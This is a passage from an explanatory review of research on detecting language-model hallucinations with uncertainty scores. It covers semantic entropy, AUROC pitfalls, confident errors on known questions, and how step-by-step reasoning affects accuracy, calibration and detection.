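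The AUROC of 0.790 covers wrong answers of every kind, so the method should do better on confabulations alone. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, because the trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in principle detect consistent errors too. This is weak evidence, since the classifier was simple and may have done poorly for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't measure how many errors are consistent.

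Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but the test used only 150 claims from one model and was much smaller than the one with short answers.

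### Results with newer models

Pawar and colleagues tested thirteen detectors in 2026 on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the AUROC of five of these detectors for GPT-5.4. "Graded similarity" measures how similar the sampled answers are without sorting them into groups. The token score uses token probabilities from all the samples. CoCoA combines the probability of the answer with its similarity to the samples. The classifier learned from labelled examples to combine semantic and token information.

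| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score | CoCoA | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Long answers | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
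| Handwritten bank checks | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on four of the seven datasets. The best detector for each dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.81, but this range overstates the performance to expect in practice, because nobody knows in advance which detector will be best. The datasets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and on every one the best detector's confidence interval overlaps with at least one other detector's.

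Semantic entropy may have done poorly because of how the answers were grouped, rather than because GPT-5.4 repeats the same errors every time. Pawar and colleagues grouped two answers together if their similarity score was above a cutoff, whereas Farquhar and colleagues tested whether each answer implied the other. Two long summaries that differ in a single figure can easily pass a similarity cutoff. On the financial summaries and the bank checks, the graded measure did far better than semantic entropy with the same samples, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping missed.

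Token probabilities only partly fill the gap. Pawar and colleagues found that, among hallucinations whose samples had all fallen into one group, between 21% and 56% had a lower token score than the median correct answer whose samples had also done so, depending on the dataset. With a useless score, this would be about 50%. The token score was more limited for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's software returned the probability of only one candidate per token. Entropy can't be computed from a single candidate, so the score measured only how much the average log-probability varied between samples.

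Across all the models in the study, classifiers that combined both kinds of information ranked first most often, in 11 of 26 comparisons. However, these classifiers need labelled hallucinations from the same kind of task, and Pawar and colleagues did not test them on tasks without such labels.

### Answer length

Some of the apparent link between uncertainty and error comes from how researchers label answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, using eight uncertainty scores, seven labelling methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets.

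They first work out what labelling mistakes do to the AUROC. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they pull the result toward 0.5. The formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every score shrinks toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of the scores should survive.

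The ranking can change if a feature of the answer, such as its length, affects both the label and the score. Greater length lowers both sequence probability and word overlap with a short reference.

Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. A score that simply counts words has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. If the labelling method marks every long answer wrong, it labels 25 short answers correct and the other 75 answers wrong, 50 of them long. With ties counted as half, the word count now has an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC of a score that was higher for short answers would drop from 0.5 to 0.17.

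Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with uncertainty scores under labels based on word overlap, but ranked last under labels from model judges. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers changed the most between the two kinds of labels.

Santilli and colleagues had four people assess each of 450 answers to see which labels to trust. The model judges' labels matched the human assessments best, while word-overlap measures depended heavily on the chosen cutoff. One version of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem by counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer, but a model could score well on it by listing several other answers along with the right one.

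Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may be another shared feature besides length, since they could make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A similar problem could arise if the same model judges the answers and produces the uncertainty score.

They show their AUROC values only in a chart, but the comparison by Janiak and colleagues gives an idea of how well uncertainty predicts hallucination when answers are labelled more accurately. When a language model judged whether answers were correct, semantic entropy still had a mean AUROC above 0.7 for both models tested, while perplexity did little better than guessing for one of them.

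### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

An AUROC is an average over all errors, so it can hide a group of errors that come with no sign of uncertainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in a place where one would not expect them, among questions that the model had already answered correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work with more prompts and a check on the method. Both papers use base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and look for errors in three steps:

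1. The model answers each question six times, once with greedy search and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference exactly, the researchers assume that the model knows the answer.
2. They ask the question again with a different introduction. One is a child's request for help with a school project. Another tells the model to be completely accurate. If the greedy answer is now wrong, it counts as a hallucination despite knowledge.
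3. They measure how certain the model was of the wrong answer. They use the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, or semantic entropy.

The base models passed the knowledge test on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions had both right and wrong answers. On the rest, the models failed all six times, so sampling more answers at this temperature rarely produced a right answer that greedy search had missed.

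With the new introductions, the base models got about 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. For instance, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

To decide which of these errors were confident, both papers choose the cutoff $t$ that makes the fewest mistakes when it treats certain answers as correct and uncertain answers as hallucinated:

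$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{hallucinations with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{correct answers with certainty} < t\} \Big)$$

The researchers used equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers to set the cutoff. With the natural proportions, correct answers would dominate, the cutoff would be lower, and more hallucinations would count as confident.

In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on known questions were above the cutoff, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives the percentages for three of the six models.

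| Measure and questions | Mistral | Mistral Instruct | Gemma Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 17.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| First-token probability, Natural Questions | 39.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens, TriviaQA | 18.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 |
| Gap between top two tokens, Natural Questions | 42.1 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
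| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 |

These percentages are shares of the errors that models made on questions they knew, not of all answers or all hallucinations. With realistic prompts, the base version of Mistral got 4.9% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong and was confident in 17.6% of those errors by first-token probability. It therefore made a confident error on about 0.9% of the questions it knew. For Natural Questions, the same calculation gives about 3.6%. The percentages exclude errors on questions the models did not know, which are far more common.

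"High certainty" can also refer to a fairly modest probability. In one test of Mistral, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a first-token probability of 0.5 as the cutoff, and about 20% of the hallucinations were above it. For the instruction-tuned version, however, about 20% of the hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits other evidence that instruction tuning makes a model's probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence. The hallucinations of Gemma 2 27B had about the same certainty as those of the smaller 9B version.

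Some of the answers counted as hallucinations may be correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists six examples. In one, Gemma was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness", which is the usual term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". In another, the instruction-tuned Gemma named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. Models are often confident in correct answers, so correct answers mislabeled as hallucinations would tend to fall in the high-certainty group. When Simhi and colleagues checked 40 hallucinations by hand for *HACK*, they found only one that was essentially correct. At that rate, mislabeled answers would explain only a small part of the 9% to 43%.

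### Are the confident errors just noise?

Any imperfect confidence score will place some hallucinations above the cutoff, so finding a few confident errors proves little. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether the same questions produced confident errors under two introductions. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, 34.5% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both. The overlap was 12.5% for random groups of hallucinations of the same size.

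This rules out pure chance, but confident errors are less distinctive than the comparison suggests. For the same model and questions, the overlap was 28.9% for the least certain hallucinations. Most of the difference from the random groups therefore seems to arise because a model is similarly certain about a question under both introductions. The contrast was clearer for the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the overlap was 31.5% for confident errors and 16.0% for the least certain ones.

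*HACK* also checks whether the six-answer test detects knowledge. Simhi and colleagues steered the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering can only bring out facts the model has already learned. It corrected 13% to 21% of the hallucinations on known TriviaQA questions, compared with 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the test, although steering left most hallucinations on known questions uncorrected.

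### Attempts to catch confident errors

Methods that make a model decline when it is uncertain will miss many of these errors, almost by definition. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues tested this approach with three measures of uncertainty, and each left a substantial share of the hallucinations undetected. A measure that counts the different answers among the samples performed worst. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, because the models gave many correct answers with low certainty.

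In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared several approaches by the share of confident errors each caught. Prompts, such as an instruction to reflect on the answer, did worst. Uncertainty scores did somewhat better, though much worse than they did on hallucinations in general. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, did best and caught confident errors nearly as well as other errors. Training them on more examples of confident errors improved the results slightly.

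The comparison is somewhat unfair to the uncertainty scores, since the researchers selected the test cases for high certainty. The probes' success is more informative because it suggests that a model's internal state can contain signs of an error that its output probabilities don't show. But probes need labelled examples and access to the activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

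### What an uncertainty score can do in practice

A detector with an AUROC well below 1 can still be useful. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and the software withholds the 30 most uncertain answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows:

| AUROC | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Error rate of the remaining 70 |
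|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.65 | 13 | 17 | 24% |
| 0.79 | 18 | 12 | 18% |
| 0.90 | 22 | 8 | 12% |

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. At that level, withholding the most uncertain answers lowers the error rate from 30% to 18%, but 12 correct answers are withheld too. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, or if a person can review the withheld answers. The uncertainty scores must be calibrated to predict how many errors remain, but not to rank answers for review.

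However, very different situations can produce the same AUROC. It would also be 0.79 if 58% of the wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than every right answer, while the other 42% were indistinguishable from right answers. In the example, withholding the most uncertain answers would first catch about 17 of the 30 errors without losing a single right answer, but would then do no better than chance at catching the other 13. Studies that report only an AUROC don't show which situation is closer to the truth.

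Catching the remaining errors requires information that the uncertainty score doesn't use, such as outside sources. A web search can turn up evidence against a false answer even when the model is confident in it. In HalluHard, web search halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5.

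## Uncertainty and hallucination in step-by-step reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, either because the prompt tells them to (chain-of-thought prompting) or because their developers trained them to do it by default (reasoning models). The steps often make answers more accurate, but they also change where a model's uncertainty shows up. The reasoning may almost completely determine the answer before the model writes it, so the answer can look certain even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to a different one.

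### Where the uncertainty is

Suppose a model follows one of two reasoning paths, each with a probability of 0.5. The first path leads to answer A with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise to B, and the second does the reverse. Whichever path the model takes, the entropy of its final answer is only 0.06 nats. But if someone samples many paths, half of them will end in A and half in B, which gives an entropy of 0.69. In general, for a question $x$, a path $z$ and an answer $a$,

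$$H(a \mid x) = H(a \mid x, z) + I(a; z \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains once the model has written the path. The second is the uncertainty that the choice of path resolves, and here it makes up about 0.64 of the 0.69 nats. A score computed from the final answer of one path leaves out the second term. To detect it, researchers have to compare several paths or look at the tokens where a path could have gone another way.

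In text models, some of these tokens commit the model to a fact. In *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions that require four linked facts. At the first token of an intermediate answer, the median entropy was 1.8 times the typical level in the same response for Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.4 and 3.4 times for two Qwen models. But only 10% to 29% of these first tokens ranked in the top tenth by entropy when compared with the 20 tokens before them, so high entropy does not reliably identify them.

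### Voting and branching

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the disagreement between paths. The model answers the same question $N$ times with random sampling, and the software discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

This can find a right answer that greedy search misses. Suppose the most probable path has a probability of 0.3 and ends in the wrong answer, 18, while three other paths have a probability of 0.2 each and all end in the right answer, 26. Sampled paths will then end in 26 twice as often as in 18.

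Voting can also make a model less accurate. If there are only two possible answers and each path has an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 paths is right about 25% of the time. With a 60% chance per path, that rises to about 75%. The share of paths that give the winning answer also serves as a confidence score, although it will be high for a false answer that the model gives nearly every time.

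Chain-of-thought decoding, which two of the same researchers, Wang and Zhou, introduced in 2024, doesn't need a special prompt or random sampling. Suppose a pen costs $2, a notebook costs $3 more than the pen, and the question is what they cost together. A model's most probable first token might be "5", which is a hasty wrong answer. A less probable first token, such as "The", might lead it to work out that the notebook costs $5 and the total is $7. The method works as follows:

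1. It takes the *k* most probable first tokens, for example ten, and continues the text from each one.
2. In each continuation, it finds the final answer and measures the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens.
3. It keeps the continuation with the largest gap.

The method relies on the observation that models tend to be more confident in an answer that follows written-out reasoning. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) reports that the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 Large on grade-school math problems from 34.8% to 63.2%. However, it would work poorly if wrong reasoning made a model as confident as correct reasoning does.

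### Does branching increase uncertainty?

Foodeei and colleagues tested their own version of this method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared ten branches with ten ordinary samples per question, both at a temperature of 0.4. The tasks were 500 questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), 500 one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval).

| Task | Predictive entropy, sampling | Predictive entropy, branching | Semantic entropy, sampling | Semantic entropy, branching |
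|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Summaries | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 1.63 |
| Programming | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy rose on all three tasks, so the branches differed more in meaning than the samples did. Predictive entropy, which is meant to measure the model's uncertainty about its wording, fell on summaries and programming but rose slightly on questions. Foodeei and colleagues conclude that a decoding method can explore more meanings while the model becomes more confident within each one.

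Both changes are hard to interpret. Branching forces the answers to start differently, and this version also removed some branches that were too similar in meaning. The higher semantic entropy is therefore partly a result of the procedure and doesn't show that the model was less certain. The paper's formula for predictive entropy adds up $-p \log p$ over the generated texts. If the reported scores follow this formula exactly, they can fall because the texts became less probable. Ten texts with a probability of 0.1 each would score 2.30, but ten with a probability of 0.01 each would score 0.46.

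A result from Foodeei and colleagues also suggests a problem with the comparison. They tested speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. In theory, this speeds up generation without changing the output probabilities. But predictive entropy on summaries fell from 0.39 to 0.31, about as much as with branching, so some of the differences may come from other settings.

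The effect on quality varied by task. The share of programming problems solved within two attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The number of faulty programs fell by 275, but 159 of these were indentation errors, so much of the improvement may have been in formatting rather than reasoning. On questions, exact matches with the reference fell from 27.6% to 24.3%, although the more confident half of the answers agreed with the reference better than before.

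None of these measures is a hallucination rate. The closest is a score from 0 to 2 for how well the article supports the summary, which hardly changed (1.84 with sampling and 1.83 with branching). The study tested only one small model. It found that branching made answers more varied, but it provides little evidence about whether branching made them more or less truthful.

### Fewer errors, but harder to detect

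Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning affects hallucination detection in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. In a first experiment, they had models answer multiple-choice questions either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and recorded the probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and for a reasoning model of the same size that DeepSeek made by training Llama on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Each pair of numbers shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

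| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Fall in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 49% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 93% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

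Reasoning made both models more accurate and much more certain, and the probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, the DeepSeek model was less accurate than Llama on all three sets but had lower entropy. (An accuracy of 91.6% on MMLU is surprisingly high for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the exact values may not be reliable.)

AUROC can fall without more errors going unnoticed. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27 out of 1,172 questions with reasoning. Reasoning may have corrected mainly the errors that were easy to detect, and the remaining 27 could have been hard to detect all along. With so few errors, the AUROC with reasoning also has a margin of error of about 0.1, which is larger than the drop.

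Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on longer answers. They used three styles of step-by-step prompt, four models with up to 70 billion parameters, three question sets and one set of news summaries. Reasoning usually reduced the share of wrong answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, it raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 35.1% when judged by wording and from 48.6% to 65.3% when judged by meaning.

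The paper reports that detection got worse in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Its detailed tables contain only 726 comparisons because one detector is missing for some tests. With 726 as the total, the share would be 61%. The table below counts the comparisons in which each detector's AUROC fell.

| Detector | Based on | AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized certainty | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 (78%) |
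| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's check of its answer against samples | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | Internal activations | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 (67%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Hidden score | Internal activations | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | Activations across several samples | 48 of 96 (50%) |
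| Attention score | Attention within one answer | 41 of 96 (43%) |

For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, with labels based on wording, the basic step-by-step prompt lowered the AUROC of seven detectors by 2 to 8 points and raised that of the eighth by about 2 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors that compare samples are more robust than those that rely on the model's own assessment. In one case, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first movie gave a wrong answer and cited sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0, although the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 samples.

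Across all the detectors, AUROC fell in 67% of comparisons when labels were based on wording, but in only 54% when they were based on meaning. Reasoning tends to make answers longer, so part of the apparent decline may come from labels that handle long answers badly. The evidence that reasoning hurts detection is fairly good for stated confidence and much weaker for detectors in general.

Reasoning did not always make answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the DeepSeek model's truthfulness fell from 56% to 21% with the basic step-by-step prompt, while Llama 8B and Mistral 7B improved slightly.

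### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Companies have reported conflicting results. DeepSeek found that its R1 model did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the difference depends on how developers train the model. Some train it on examples of long reasoning and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers to problems such as math, while others use only one of these stages.

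The table compares the accuracy of each of six reasoning models with that of a similar non-reasoning model or, for Qwen3 32B, the same model with reasoning turned off.

| Training | Model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3 32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
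| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with both stages improved on both benchmarks. Most of the others got worse on at least one. But Yao and colleagues compared models that various companies had already released, so differences in training data could also explain the pattern.

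They also treat every wrong answer as a hallucination, including answers that never finish. DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated the same flawed idea in about 15% of its wrong TriviaQA answers. The rate was 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training stages. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from loops rather than false statements.

Occasionally, the final answer didn't match the reasoning. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one model concluded in its reasoning that it was Freddie Keppard but then answered Fred Hager. (The benchmark's reference answer is Keppard, but the bandleader was Jelly Roll Morton.) Such mismatches made up 1% to 5% of the wrong answers from the three models that Yao and colleagues checked.

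To see whether the models' uncertainty still matched their accuracy, Yao and colleagues had them answer each TriviaQA question ten times. They used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as the confidence score, and then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the questions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

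Here $n_b$ is the number of questions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model had 90% agreement on every question but was right on 70% of them, its ECE would be 0.20.

The error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. It also rose for two models trained only on examples, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for the other.

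Yao and colleagues link poor calibration to more hallucination, but Qwen3 14B is a counterexample on TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 62.3% while its calibration got much worse. Training can therefore make a model's confidence less reliable without reducing its accuracy. These results are from 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

### Uncertainty that carries over from earlier steps

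Errors can compound over a long chain of steps, and uncertainty may carry over from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues studied this in 100 responses to difficult research questions from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They measured the uncertainty of each step as its average negative log-probability per token. Across 839 pairs of adjacent steps, the uncertainty of a step had a correlation of 0.456 with that of the previous step.

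When the previous step was scored without the question or the earlier reasoning, its uncertainty had almost no correlation with the next step's (0.048). So a high score in the middle of a response may partly reflect uncertainty that was already present, as well as new uncertainty about the current step.

Much of this correlation comes from differences between responses, since a hard question can raise a model's uncertainty at every step. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each response's average uncertainty, the correlation fell to 0.171. They also note that the data are observational and can't show that uncertainty at one step causes uncertainty at the next.

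A second experiment does show that earlier text changes the uncertainty of an answer. Llama 3.1 8B was given an answer to the first part of a two-part question, sometimes a wrong one, and then answered the second part. The researchers measured the model's confidence in the same second answer with and without the earlier reasoning. The model was more confident with it in 64% of 1,042 cases, and the typical probability per token rose by about a third on average. The effect did not differ reliably between right first answers and wrong ones that were far from the truth, so a mistaken first step can still make the model more confident in what follows.

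Zhang and colleagues therefore propose comparing a token's uncertainty with that of the tokens just before it. The local rank of token $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W}^{t-1}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_i < a_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a_t)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the uncertainty of token $i$ and $W$ is the number of earlier tokens, which they set to 20. With a window of four, a token with an uncertainty of 0.5 has a rank of 1 after tokens at 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, but a rank of 0 after tokens at 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.0.

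LoRU uses the rank to determine which parts of the response count, but calculates the score from the original uncertainty values. One version uses the five-token stretch with the highest average rank. Another divides the response into blocks of 20 tokens and uses the highest-ranked token in each, and a third gives more weight to sentences with high ranks. None requires extra training or model runs.

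The paper reports that LoRU improved AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings, by an average of 5.5% in relative terms. But these figures use the best of two or three versions in each setting, chosen after seeing the results. If every version had an independent 50% chance of helping, the best of two would improve 75% of settings and the best of three 87.5%. The versions are not independent, so the rate expected by chance is probably lower, but 76.9% is still weak evidence that LoRU helps.

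A fairer comparison uses the version with blocks on its own, which improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and score on the four-part questions. The results were still close to guessing. For a score based on the largest jump in uncertainty, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.56 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.46 to 0.53 with a small Qwen model. Comparing nearby tokens seems sensible, but it is not yet a reliable detector for this kind of question.

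### Models that reason about images

The clearest example of reasoning hiding a model's uncertainty comes from models that take images as well as text. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked four of them 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, using greedy search for all answers. The AUROC in the table measures how well entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

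| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Answer entropy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 17 | 0.602 | 0.608 |

The entropy of the answer predicted errors very well for the Qwen model without reasoning, but no better than chance for the version with reasoning. Singal explains that the reasoning had nearly determined the answer by the time the model wrote it. If the reasoning concludes that there is a dog in the picture, "yes" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the dog exists. The term $H(a \mid x, z)$ in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero for both right and wrong answers. The average entropy of the reasoning text still has some predictive value because the model wrote that text before its answer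 was determined.

The two Qwen models were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. GLM's answer entropy also remained useful even though GLM reasoned on nearly every question. Whether reasoning hides the uncertainty therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

Singal reports an AUROC of 0.786 for the Qwen model's reasoning entropy and 0.776 for its reasoning length when these questions are combined with a harder set about illusions, charts and edited images. Both values are higher than those for either set alone (0.647 and 0.764 for entropy, 0.710 and 0.708 for length). The harder set had longer reasoning and more wrong "yes" answers (129 against 34). The combined AUROC therefore partly reflects how well the scores separate hard questions from easy ones, and the separate values are a better guide.

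In a smaller test on a more varied set of 300 questions, reasoning entropy again did better than answer entropy, with an AUROC of 0.680 against 0.595. The gap was largest for free-form answers, at 0.733 against 0.467.

Even with these signals, the reasoning model was less accurate than the version without reasoning at similar coverage. On the questions about objects, its accuracy was only 71.0%, mainly because it gave no clear answer to 22% of them. Leaving out the unclear answers raised accuracy to 91.1%. Also leaving out the fifth of the remaining answers with the longest reasoning raised it to 93.8%, with 62.7% of the questions still answered. The version without reasoning reached 96.7% at about the same coverage, using only the entropy of its answers.

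Singal did not test random sampling, which might recover some of the lost signal. The model would have to generate new reasoning for each sample, since sampling only the final "yes" or "no" after the same reasoning would nearly always give the same answer.

A decoding method can also respond to uncertainty while the model is still reasoning. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied image-and-text models with about 7 billion parameters. It found that entropy was often high at words such as "because", "however" and "wait", and that invented details often followed these words. Hiding high-entropy tokens from the models hurt their performance more than hiding other tokens, especially early in the reasoning.

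Their method, LEAD, delays the choice of a token when entropy is high. Normally, a model picks a token $v$ and feeds the list of numbers that represents it, the embedding $e(v)$, into the next step. When entropy rises, LEAD instead feeds in an average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,e(v)$$

If "dog" has a probability of 0.6 and "cat" has 0.4, the next step receives a mixture of the two, so the model doesn't have to commit to either. LEAD returns to ordinary decoding as soon as entropy falls below its level at the last switch, then stays there for a minimum number of steps to avoid constant switching. At the start of each uncertain stretch, it also mixes in the embeddings of the markers that surround an image in the input. This "visual anchor" is meant to direct the model's attention back to the image.

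On MMHalu, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, LEAD raised the score of R1-Onevision 7B from 3.52 to 3.80 and that of Vision-R1 7B from 3.64 to 3.89. Without the visual anchor, the scores were 3.59 and 3.69, so switching alone accounts for about a quarter of the first gain and a fifth of the second. On Bingo, another hallucination test, switching alone accounted for a little under half of the gain in both models.

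Switching did better than always or never averaging the embeddings, which suggests that entropy is a useful signal for when to change the decoding. But most of the improvement on MMHalu seems to come from directing the model back to the image, which has no direct equivalent for a text model answering from memory.
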